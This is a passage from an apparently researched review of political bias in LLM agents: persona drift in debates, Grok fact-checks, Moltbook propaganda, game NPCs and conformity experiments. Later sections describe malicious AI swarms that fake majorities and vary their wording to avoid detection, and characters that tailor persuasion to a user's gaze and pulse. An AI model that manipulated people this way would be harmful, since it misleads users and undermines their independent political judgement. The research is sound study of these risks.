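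Drift and exaggeration therefore appear under different conditions. Drift is most likely when an agent talks for many turns and little in the conversation restates its persona. Exaggeration is most likely when the prompt is full of partisan material and the model has to write one short post, or when the agent is trying to persuade an audience. Nudo and colleagues' prompt asked for a reply of at most 100 characters that fitted the user's profile, which leaves little room for more than a slogan. A game character with a long partisan backstory might show both patterns, exaggerating its views at first and softening them as the conversation goes on, but neither experiment followed agents through that sequence.

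### Whose arguments do models accept?

An agent can also drift because its model accepts some speakers' arguments more readily than others'. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) turned 5,376 debates from Debate.org into conversations with four Qwen and Llama models. By the fifth turn, the models endorsed the arguments of 39.0 percent of left-wing debaters, 15.5 percent of right-wing ones and 3.3 percent of those on the radical right.

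Those debaters mostly defended different positions, so the gap might only mean that the models agreed with left-wing policies. Elbouanani and colleagues therefore generated debaters from each political camp who argued for both sides of every question. A left-wing debater might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing one because it gives the state too much power. When debaters argued for a conservative position, the models endorsed 37.0 percent of left-wing debaters and 10.8 percent of radical-right ones. Across all positions, after adjustment for other differences, left-wing debaters were 13.6 percentage points more likely than right-wing ones to be endorsed. They kept their advantage when two opponents shared a conversation, so the models were not simply agreeing with whoever spoke last.

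Some of the gap may come from the arguments themselves. A case built on workers' living costs may be acceptable to more people than one built on national tradition, even if both are argued equally well. Human checkers reviewed a sample for comparable quality, but that can't remove the difference in content. The models preferred the winner chosen by Debate.org's voters in 56.9 percent of cases. They therefore judged differently from the voters, but the comparison doesn't show who judged better, so it can't settle how much of the gap comes from the arguments.

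Retraining again changed the result. Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen models on political articles about the same 52,304 subjects, taken from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. In the smaller model, the left had a 13.1-point advantage after training on Wikipedia, and the right had a 1.2-point advantage after training on Grokipedia. In the larger model, the left's advantage was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 points with Grokipedia.

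These findings are compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's, in which models' answers moved sharply right for a self-described conservative who made no argument. A model can give a conservative the answer it predicts they want and still shift little in response to a conservative argument. Agents in a group mostly exchange arguments, so this resistance to conservative arguments may matter more there.

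### Groups that develop a bias of their own

Testing a single agent doesn't always show what a group will do. In Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), groups of 24 agents played a game in which the software repeatedly picked two of them and asked each to choose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five turns, and the prompt didn't mention a wider group. Every group still settled on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

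Some letters won much more often than others, even when the model showed no initial preference between them. Offered Q and M, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8 percent of the time on its first turn. The bias came from how the model responded to its history. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. By the third turn, M's overall share was 56.3 percent, and each successful match then made M more likely to succeed again.

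Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose the letter the group had rejected. The share of such agents needed to convert all the other agents ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have been reproducing research from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified a coordination game and the benefit of repeating a successful choice. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models treated the game as having a single partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, the whole group would never have agreed. The reply is strongest on the collective bias, because the tendency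 for M to beat Q is not in any textbook. The agreement itself is less surprising, since the game rewarded it.

Letters have no political content, and people who argue about abortion don't earn points for matching. The closest political equivalent may be word choice, such as whether a community says "estate tax" or "death tax". If a similar process applies to these words, agents that mostly read each other, as on the agent-only social network Moltbook, could settle on a loaded term that their model doesn't favour when tested alone.

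*Project Sid* tested a committed minority in a Minecraft village, where 25 agents lived under a law that took 20 percent of their goods as tax. Three further agents campaigned either for or against taxation, and the villagers voted on amendments halfway through each 20-minute run. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the rate fell to between 5 and 10 percent and payments fell to about 9 percent. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose. When the designers blocked any change to the law, payments stayed the same, so the campaigners seem to have influenced behaviour through the vote. Each condition had only four runs. Because the designers chose the campaigners' side, the test shows that planted agents can swing a vote, but not which way the model's own leaning would have moved it.

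The report also describes the spread of a religion among 500 agents. The designers gave 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion, a strong drive to convert others. The number of converts rose steadily over two hours. But an agent counted as a direct convert once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", even while turning a priest down, and it could never lose that status, so the count could not fall. The count measures how widely a topic spread in a single run and is weak evidence of how many agents adopted the religion.

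### Keeping agents in character

Piao and colleagues tried to reduce drift with prompts alone. After an agent wrote a message, the model had to check whether the message was persuasive enough for the assigned opinion, and rewrite it if not. The model made similar checks after the agent reflected or changed its opinion. The prompts also listed ten reasons that people with that opinion typically give. Piao and colleagues measured how far an agent ended up from its assigned opinion, in steps on the five-step scale. The table shows the average across the nine topics.

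| Model | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The reduction in drift ranged from 4.89 percent for GPT-3.5 on the death penalty to 51.26 percent for Llama on immigration. Most of the drift remained in nearly every case. A list of typical reasons might also make agents on the same side sound alike, which would replace some of the drift with caricature, and the measure wouldn't detect that.

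More capable models have not solved the problem. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars over 20 rounds. After each round the agents rated six statements, and the researchers converted the ratings into a score from −1 (against) to +1 (for). Some groups had a mixture of views, while in others the personas were firmly committed to opposite sides. The table shows the standard deviation of the final scores, which is low if the agents converged.

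| Model | Mixed group (0.47 at the start) | Committed personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | – |

Agents running on GPT-4.1, one of the older models, stayed in two separate camps, and those who supported subsidies became more extreme. Agents running on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 largely gave way. Only 60 percent of Claude Opus 5's committed agents finished on the side where they started.

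Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also ran the committed personas without any discussion, a comparison missing from the earlier debate experiments. Without it, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, agents gave way to other agents' arguments in only some of the models, most clearly in Claude Opus 5. That differs from the steady pull in the worked example, and it suggests that some of the drift in earlier debates came from agents yielding to other speakers. Yielding can't explain why Taubenfeld and colleagues' Republican agents became more moderate when talking only with each other, but those agents ran on much older models.

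The models ranked in a similar order on a second topic, the four-day working week. Both topics are economic, and the study measured how much of their assigned stance agents lost, not whether they moved left. It therefore can't show whether newer models still pull groups towards a left-leaning default. But it means a result from one model may not hold for another, even one from the same company.

### Why simulated readers can't stand in for people

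Some researchers use such simulations to predict how people would respond to a news feed or a campaign. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) checked one step of that process against real people. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion.

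When given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent error in either direction, but they still missed individuals' final answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. All six models changed their answers more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. They also gave too many neutral answers.

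When the models had to invent the starting opinions from the personal details, they could not reproduce people's final views at all. Most simulations of social media work this way. Each round also builds on the opinions from the last, so even a simulation that starts with real opinions can move steadily away from anything people would do.

A simulation can also get the direction of opinion change wrong. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' simulation, like-minded agents became more moderate, while like-minded people in the English experiment became more polarised. A platform that relied on the simulation might conclude that grouping users by party would moderate their views.

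When one model plays both the speaker and the audience, an agent may accept a left-leaning argument only because the model favors text like its own. People also have memories, loyalties and interests that no persona prompt contains, and they can ignore an agent or log off. Measuring an effect on people requires human participants and a comparison group that spends time in the same environment without the slanted agents.

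## What has been observed of such agents in virtual worlds and on public platforms?

Companies have already released language-model characters in games, virtual worlds and the comment threads of social networks. Researchers have measured some of what these agents post on social networks, but they know almost nothing about the politics of the ones in games.

### Characters that talk to players

Horizon Worlds is Meta's platform for user-made virtual worlds, which people visit together as avatars. In September 2025, Meta let all creators add NPCs that hold spoken conversations, according to UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025). Meta chose the model, Llama 4, and pays to run it. Each world's creator writes the character's backstory, instructions and guardrails. At launch, only adults in the United States could talk to these characters. For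 everyone else, creators could supply fixed lines that bypass the model.

Meta's *How to Design NPC Behaviors* estimates that adding such a character takes about half an hour. The creator describes the character and marks out a zone in front of it, and any player who walks into the zone joins the conversation. The creator's script can also tell the character about events as they happen, such as a ship blowing up. A script could just as easily tell the character that the mayor has raised taxes. The model would then supply the character's opinion of the mayor, unless the creator's instructions covered taxes.

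Meta tells users on a help page that these characters run on language models, though they "may appear similar to other characters". It adds that the system also picks up things people say near a character by accident. Meta doesn't say on the page who wrote a character's instructions or what they are.

Llama 4 leaned mildly left in Törnberg and Schimmel's compass test, but that result is a poor guide to the political leanings of a Horizon character, because the model was tested without a backstory and outside a game.

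The future of these characters is unclear. *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026) reports that Meta decided in March to drop Horizon Worlds from its headsets, then kept support for older worlds only. Meta is now moving most worlds to a new phone app called Horizon Create.

Roblox, a platform of user-made games with 138 million daily users, divides the work similarly. It supplies an open-source model that it has modified, as described in Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing Text Generation API*. The game's developer writes the system prompt, and the player's words become the user prompt. The example in Roblox's *TextGenerator* is a talking beaver that keeps mentioning its dam, and players see its replies but not the system prompt.

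In other cases, the person running a character can choose its model and write its persona. This is true of bots on Discord, a chat service organised into group servers, which labels their accounts as bots. Players have also used Mantella, an unofficial modification, to add talking characters to the fantasy game Skyrim. Anyone who installs Mantella knows that a model generates the characters' speech, but a visitor to someone else's virtual world may not know this about the characters there.

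### AI that builds a world and AI that speaks in it

Reports about AI in games often concern how people make the games. *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the company's figure for October 2026, which counts games whose creators used AI to speed up development. It doesn't show how many contain a character that runs on a model. *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) reports that users have published 70,000 games with Build, Roblox's tool for making a game from written descriptions, but this figure doesn't show how many contain such characters either. Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools* presents one tool for generating environments and another for conversational characters.

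The distinction between text written before release and live speech matters for political slant. If a model writes the posters on a virtual town hall, it may slant them, but every player sees the same posters and a reviewer can read them before release. A character that speaks live can say something different to each player, and nobody can check its lines in advance. Some developers compromise by having a model write many versions of the dialogue before launch and a simple program pick among them during play, so a reviewer can still read every line beforehand.

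### No measurements of political slant in game characters

In November 2026, Mian, Bradbury and colleagues reviewed the research on game characters run by language models (*LLM-based NPCs in Video Games*). They screened 377 papers and analysed 42. Of these, 20 were about characters for players, and the other 22 covered broader simulations and agents, including many that complete tasks in Minecraft. The user of a Minecraft agent is typically a researcher or a training program rather than a player.

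Eleven of the 42 papers named bias as a concern, but the review reports no measurement of political slant in any of them. No published study seems to have tested whether the characters in a commercial game or virtual world lean left or right. The closest is *Project Sid*, in which agents voted on taxes in a Minecraft world with no human players.

The review covers papers from three databases up to February 2026, and leaves out most preprints and all reports from game companies. But its search terms combined game characters, language models and dialogue, so the search should have found a study of what NPCs say about politics if one of those databases had listed it.

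Most studies measured whether players enjoyed the game or found the characters believable, but a believable character can still be politically slanted. Outsiders would struggle to test for slant by re-running the published systems. Mian and colleagues found that 32 papers withheld their full prompts and eight didn't clearly name the model.

There are reasons to expect some of a model's defaults to show up in the characters it plays. In 37 of the 42 papers, the main way to control a character was to describe its role in the prompt. One research team found that short personality descriptions couldn't cover every situation, and that GPT filled the gaps with violence they hadn't intended. A model could likewise fall back on its default position when a character's description doesn't cover taxes or immigration. Only two of the 42 systems had safeguards that operated during the game.

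### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test whether game characters lean politically without recruiting players. They would need a game in which they can swap the language model, and perhaps 20 characters with no politics in their backstories, such as an innkeeper, a guard and a ferryman. A program acting as a visitor would raise real political issues and disputes from the game's world, such as a grain tax or refugees at the gate. Its prompts would come in pairs, with the visitor siding with the landlord in one and the tenants in the other. People from different political parties would then rate the characters' lines without knowing which model produced them.

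The same model should answer the same questions outside the game, to show how much the persona changes its answers. Running the characters on a copy of the model tuned to lean the other way, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did with their debaters, would show whether the model's leaning is the cause. Some visitors should never mention politics, because a character that shows a leaning only when asked will affect far fewer players than one that brings up the subject itself.

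Measuring the effect on players would take a much larger experiment. Players on one server talk to each other, so researchers would have to assign whole servers at random to slanted, balanced or scripted characters. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

players. An effect of 0.1, which is what remained after three weeks when Velez and colleagues' chatbot praised social media, requires 1,568 people per group. Assigning whole servers multiplies this by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of players on a server and ρ is the correlation between their views. With 20 players per server and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 3,060 players on 153 servers. The user studies in Mian and colleagues' review typically had 25 to 30 participants.

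### Grok in public threads

More is known about Grok because its replies on X are public. Anyone can tag its account under a post, and Grok answers in the thread. xAI chooses the model and writes its persona in the system prompts. The account's name shows readers that they are reading Grok, but not which instructions it had that day.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months after Grok joined public threads. Politics was the most common topic, appearing in 38 percent of them. About 80 percent of the requests were replies within an existing thread. Users mostly wanted information (37 percent) or asked whether something was true (18 percent), while 12.5 percent sought an opinion or support in an argument.

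The typical reply reached few people, with a median of 44 views and no likes, and three-quarters of the users in the sample had called on Grok only once. A few replies may have spread widely, which the median would not show, and people's habits may have changed since those early months.

Grok could favour one side when users ask it to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests made to Grok and Perplexity's rival account between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats.

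Both models were also more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. This is the clearest partisan pattern researchers have measured in Grok's public replies, but it isn't necessarily bias. Renault and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters show the same pattern, as they would if those posts contained more errors.

Users' choice of posts also affects how many negative verdicts each party receives. Suppose, hypothetically, that users ask about 600 Republican posts and 400 Democratic ones, and that half of each are false. A perfectly accurate model would publish 300 negative verdicts on Republicans and 200 on Democrats. Someone scrolling through X could mistake this difference for political bias, although it comes entirely from the users' choices.

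Partisan bias would appear as more mistakes against one party than the other, but the existing samples are too small to show this reliably. On 100 posts that human fact-checkers also rated, Grok's public account agreed with them 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64 percent of the time. A later version of the study, cited in Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), used 188 posts and found a smaller gap, 57.9 against 59.3 percent. Testing for bias would require splitting those posts by party and then by correct verdict, which would leave at most 47 in the smallest group.

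Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface agreed with fact-checkers more often than the public account on X did. Most political tests are run through that interface, so their results may not reflect what people see on X.

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, a 10 percent sample of those using phrases such as "is this true". That implies roughly 8,000 such requests a day. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 percent of the posts true, so it was not simply approving or rejecting whatever users showed it. Only 30 percent of its answers named or linked to a source. Another 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, which gives readers little to check if they suspect a slant.

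In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently. Naming Perplexity had no such effect, so Grok's reputation seems to influence readers separately from the content of its fact-checks.

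None of these three studies scored Grok's replies for their stance on policy. The best replies to score would be those to users who asked for an opinion or asked who was right. Bobek and colleagues included replies from May 2025, when Grok's replies mentioned "white genocide" unprompted, but sorted them by topic and not by political direction.

### Political propaganda on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened in January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, but people may watch. The person who registers an agent chooses its model and writes its prompt. By 12 February, the site had more than 2.6 million registered agents.

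*Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) examined 673,127 posts and 879,606 comments, collected up to 5 March. GPT-4o mini labelled whether each post was political and whether it was propaganda. A post counted as propaganda if it used persuasive techniques, such as slogans or appeals to fear, in a deliberate attempt to steer a group's attitudes or behaviour. Two experts also labelled 800 of the posts and mostly agreed with the model's labels.

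Only 2.5 percent of the posts were political, and 42 percent of those were propaganda, or 1.0 percent of all posts. More than half of the propaganda appeared in the site's general community, where it made up only 0.9 percent of posts. A few tiny communities consisted mostly of propaganda, such as "26elections", where it accounted for 22 of 27 posts.

Of the 93,714 agents in the data, only 1,402 posted any political propaganda, and 50 of those, or 3.5 percent, wrote 49 percent of it. The paper's abstract gives the figures as 4 percent of the agents that posted propaganda and 51 percent of the propaganda posts. The 50 agents, about 0.05 percent of all agents in the data, averaged nearly 70 propaganda posts each, while the other 1,352 averaged fewer than three.

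Other agents mostly didn't reply to political propaganda with more of it. Of the comments under such posts, 69 percent were neither political nor propaganda, and 6.6 percent were political propaganda. That is about three times the 2.1 percent found under ordinary posts, so the propaganda either prompted some similar replies or attracted agents that would have written such comments anyway.

Jose and colleagues measured how much campaigning took place on Moltbook, but they didn't sort the propaganda into left and right or compare agents by model. Their results therefore don't show whether the models' usual left-leaning positions appeared there.

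### Interaction without much influence

Other studies suggest that agents on Moltbook had little effect on each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) converted posts into numerical representations of their meaning and tracked them from day to day. On average, posts soon settled around the same mix of subjects, but individual posts stayed very different from one another. Agents barely changed in response to feedback or to the agents they talked with. Li, Li and Zhou call this "interaction without influence".

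New phrases also kept appearing in the agents' vocabulary while old ones dropped out. This is evidence against the idea, suggested by Flint Ashery and colleagues' letter game, that agents who mostly read each other will settle on shared terms. But Li, Li and Zhou didn't track competing political terms such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and agents could settle on one of these while the rest of their vocabulary kept changing.

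In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied 122,438 posts from the site's first days. They grouped the discussions into six broad themes, which included AI identity and consciousness, software tools and markets, but not politics. Most posts had a neutral tone. A few agents attracted much of the attention, and agents seldom replied to those who had replied to them. Li, Li and Zhou found no agent that stayed influential over time, so the agents that attracted attention early probably didn't keep it.

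This differs from the simulations in which agents gave way to each other's arguments. In those, a handful of agents discussed one assigned topic for many rounds. On Moltbook, 69 percent of the posts in Jose and colleagues' data had no comments. An agent that reads a political post once and moves on has little opportunity to change its position.

### People behind the agents

Jose and colleagues warn that one person may control several agents on Moltbook and that people may post there while pretending to be agents. Li, Li and Zhou's description of the platform as having no human users in the loop is therefore too simple, and the 50 accounts that posted half of the political propaganda could belong to far fewer than 50 people.

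If a campaigner told an agent to promote a candidate, its posts reflect the campaigner's politics, not the model's. Community names like "26elections" and "gotv" (short for "get out the vote") suggest that some owners had this purpose. To isolate the models' own leanings, researchers would need to know each agent's model and prompt, then look only at agents whose owners had never mentioned politics. The public posts include neither the prompts nor any proof that a machine wrote the text.

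## How could agents distort political opinion in a shared virtual world?

If a hundred AI shopkeepers in a virtual city all favour rent control, a campaigner may have instructed them to, or they may run on one model with an unintended leaning that way. A visitor would hear the same opinions in either case. But only a campaigner can choose targets, hide the links between characters and change tactics when something fails.

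Agents could affect political opinion through apparent majorities, persuasion by individual characters, a political tilt that many characters share, or the world's quests, news and rules. Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects on real political issues in a populated virtual world, so the case for each depends on its assumptions and on evidence from other settings.

### Apparent majorities

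Voinea, Vică and colleagues (2026), in *Avatarobots and the crisis of democracy*, use the word "avatarobot" for a digital agent that resembles a human being, usually in speech and behaviour, and runs at least partly without continuous human control. They argue that avatarobots can fabricate "synthetic majorities" in immersive worlds. For that to change anyone's opinion, three things have to be true:

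1. Most of the agents a visitor meets take the same side.
2. The visitor takes them for people, or responds to them as if they were.
3. People move towards the opinion that most of those around them seem to hold.

Visitors would then move towards a position that few real people in the world may hold.

In the best-known experiment on conformity to a majority, Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people's answers moved towards the group's. *Social Conformity in Immersive Virtual Environments* (Kyrlitsias, Michael-Grigoriou and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test in virtual reality with 38 people. Each participant sat with four animated agents, saw the lines for five seconds and answered last. Participants judged the same comparisons twice, once after the agents had answered correctly and once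 after the agents had answered wrongly.

People made more mistakes after the agents gave wrong answers, with a median of one extra mistake in six. Kyrlitsias and colleagues count 63 percent of participants as conforming, compared with 8 percent in an earlier study with an easier task. But the 63 percent seems to include anyone who made a single extra mistake, which some people would do by chance on a hard task. The researchers think people used the agents' answers as information, because computers are good at comparing lengths. People may trust an agent less on a political question, such as whether to cap rents.

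Moral judgements are closer to politics. In Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), *Moral conformity in a digital world*, 138 British students first judged privately whether the people in 20 short stories were mainly good or bad. One story was about a woman who spanked her child for getting bad grades. The students later answered again in virtual reality, after three avatars each gave the opposite answer. They switched 30 percent of the time when they believed people controlled the avatars, and 26 percent when they believed AI did. In a separate experiment with three real people in the room, Polish students switched 43 percent of the time.

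No group answered twice without any pressure, so some of the switching may be ordinary inconsistency. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgements are fairly stable over about a week, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7. That is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that people's underlying judgements follow a bell curve, with half of them on each side of the line between "good" and "bad". If the correlation between the two occasions is ρ, the share of people who switch for no particular reason is

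arccos(ρ) / π

This gives 30 percent for a correlation of 0.6 and 25 percent for 0.7, which is about as much switching as the avatars produced. The share would be lower for stories on which most people agreed. Random switching would also go about equally in both directions, but the observed switching was clearly lopsided for 12 or 13 of the 20 stories. So the avatars probably had some effect, but it may be much smaller than the headline figures.

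### Several agents against one person

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether several agents influence a person more than one does. They recruited English-speaking adults online and analysed the results of 93 who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone knew they were talking to AI. The agents made the same arguments in every condition, so only the number of agents changed.

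When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away. The difference of 0.67 has a margin of error of roughly 0.46, so the true effect could be small or very large. Five agents didn't shift people significantly more than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people push back when the pressure becomes too obvious, but with about 30 people in each group, this result could also be chance.

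When the agents agreed with participants, the participants' views became more extreme by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five, so the effect did not rise steadily with the number of agents.

Participants also felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents. One person reported it with one agent, four with three agents and six with five. A participant in the largest group compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". But participants did not rate the agents' opinions as more informative when more agents agreed. That makes sense, because five copies of one model repeating an argument provide no more evidence than one copy.

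Agents can exert some pressure on people without passing for human, although passing may help. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents talked in pairs over 40 rounds and gradually settled on a common description. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they took for an AI, but this reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

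Voinea and colleagues propose three criteria for judging political speech in shared virtual worlds. Authenticity means somebody is responsible for the speech, non-domination means economic power doesn't control it, and verifiability means people can check its origin. They use these criteria to derive guidelines for designing and governing virtual worlds meant to serve as democratic public spheres.

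A hidden campaign of paid agents would fail all three tests. A model's unintended political leaning is harder to judge. If a hundred characters run on one model, and each carries a label that truthfully names the world's owner, visitors can check where every remark comes from and the owner can answer for it, but the characters still seem to hold a hundred separate opinions. To reveal the false majority, the labels would also have to show which characters share a model.

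### Campaigns that create the majority on purpose

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how agents could distort political opinion deliberately. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common objective while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's responses. Such agents also need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Characters that merely share a political leaning may also have identities and memories, but they have no common objective.

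According to Schroeder and colleagues, a swarm of agents could plant the same story in separate communities and "like" its own posts, so that people on both sides of politics see what looks like broad agreement. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the most successful ones. Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted identical text at the same time, whereas a swarm can vary its wording and timing. A swarm can also damage a crowd's combined judgement, which is only reliable if its members judge independently.

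The article describes these harms as conditional, and past campaigns are a reason for caution. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues respond that the operation was slow and expensive because it relied on human labour, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

Cheaper text doesn't necessarily help a campaign reach more people. If it produces ten times as many posts, most may still reach only the same 1 percent of users. A virtual world could be different because an agent can walk up to a visitor and start talking. The world's owner can place agents wherever visitors gather, while an outside campaign first has to get its accounts past the owner's controls.

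### Characters that watch and adapt

In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion*, Rosenberg (2023) is concerned with characters that adjust their arguments to one person in real time, and compares such a "virtual spokesperson" to a thermostat.

| Part of the system | Thermostat | Virtual spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The chosen temperature | A sponsor's agenda |
| Sensor | A thermometer | A headset that tracks movement, gaze and expression |
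| Controller | A switch for the heater | An AI agent that chooses what to say |
| What it controls | The house | The user |

In Rosenberg's example, someone sits in a virtual coffeehouse while a couple at the next table praises their new car. Software has chosen the couple's age, clothes and way of speaking to suit the listener. The couple talks more about performance if the listener's pupils widen at the mention of horsepower, and drops the subject of self-driving if the listener's blood pressure rises. Rosenberg argues that the same method could promote propaganda.

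Virtual worlds could become unusually effective tools of political persuasion if a platform can read a person's reactions, a character can use those reactions to become more persuasive, and someone with an agenda will pay for this.

A virtual character trying to change someone's opinion on immigration can't measure that opinion directly through a headset, and physical reactions are an ambiguous guide to it. Pupils also widen in dim light, and a rise in blood pressure could mean anger at a policy or at the person defending it. The character could ask the listener what they think, but then it wouldn't need the sensors.

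There is little evidence that adapting to a person live makes agents much more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual made them barely more persuasive, although the models worked through text and had no access to participants' faces. Rosenberg cites research on faces and gestures that suggests adaptation could matter more, including an experiment in which blending a viewer's features into a candidate's face made the viewer 20 percent more likely to vote for that candidate. But that experiment used pictures of politicians rather than characters that hold a conversation.

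*Listening and Mirroring* (2026) studied live AI characters in virtual reality, some of which imitated the user's behaviour or responded closely to what the user said. It measured how empathetic, human and eerie the characters seemed, not whether they changed users' opinions. In Kyrlitsias and colleagues' experiment, eye contact made the agents feel more present but did not increase conformity.

The evidence is somewhat better for influence through overheard conversations. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) cites a study in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they watched a robot persuade another agent than when they were persuaded directly. A listener who isn't the apparent target may have less reason to resist.

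All of this requires a sponsor with a goal. Rosenberg's loop doesn't apply to a character with an unintended leaning, because the character has no target to steer towards. A similar loop could arise by accident if a developer tunes characters to keep people talking, but those characters would probably end up agreeing with each visitor.

### A hundred characters on one model

Agents can share a political leaning without anyone arranging it. If one model produces the speech of many characters, and some of its leaning persists across their different personas, their average opinion will lean the same way. Adding more characters from the same model won't cancel the lean, because they share it.

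To see why, give each character a score for how far left or right its remarks fall. Measure the scores from the average across all the models that a developer might have chosen. Let s² be the variance of these scores, which measures how widely they spread, and let r be the correlation between any two characters in the same world. The variance of the average of n characters is

s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With s = 1 and 100 independent characters, r is 0 and the variance is 0.01. The average would typically fall about 0.1 from the centre, because the characters' individual quirks mostly cancel out. If r is 0.5, the variance is 0.505 and the average typically falls about 0.71 from the centre, roughly as far as the average of two independent characters would. Using a thousand characters would barely change this, since the variance cannot fall below 0.5.

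Using several models helps only if their leanings differ. Suppose a developer divides the characters equally among five models, and characters on the same model still have a correlation of 0.5. The variance falls to 0.105 if different models' leanings are unrelated, but only to 0.425 if characters on different models have a correlation of 0.4. The second case may be more realistic, because leading models from different companies gave very similar answers to the Swiss questionnaire.

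The formula also leaves out any leaning that all the available models share. If every model a developer could choose leans left, the average includes that shared lean in full, however the developer mixes the models.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, and no published study seems to have measured r for characters in a game. It should be lower when personas are detailed and varied, and higher on subjects that no persona covers. Conversation between characters could also raise r, as when agents' opinions converge in simulations. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that how readily a model follows a wrong majority depends on whether the other participants belong to its own group, so characters that know they share a model might influence each other differently from characters that run on different models.

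Characters can express a political slant without changing visitors' opinions. Models that weren't instructed to persuade had little or no measurable effect in one-to-one experiments. A hundred characters might have a larger effect if the pressure Song and colleagues observed also arises when nobody scripts the agents to agree, but that remains untested.

### Quests, histories, news and moderation

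A virtual world can have a political slant even if none of its characters mentions politics. A developer might ask a model to write the quests, the history of a fictional kingdom and the daily news on the town noticeboard. If the model's political bias affects what it writes, and players apply what they absorb to real life, the world could influence their politics.

Suppose a model writing quests always makes the landlord the villain and the tenants' leader the person who needs help. A player can ignore a shopkeeper's opinion about rent, but can't finish the quest without helping the tenants. An operator could request such a plot, or a model could produce it because similar stories are common in its training data. Bruinsma and colleagues found that models often wrote one-sided texts about policy proposals, so a slant in quests is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

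Players also may not apply the lesson to real rents. A fictional landlord provides no evidence about housing policy, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, facts, or claims that looked like facts, accounted for most of the persuasion. Real-world news shown inside a game is more likely to have an effect, because players have reason to believe it.

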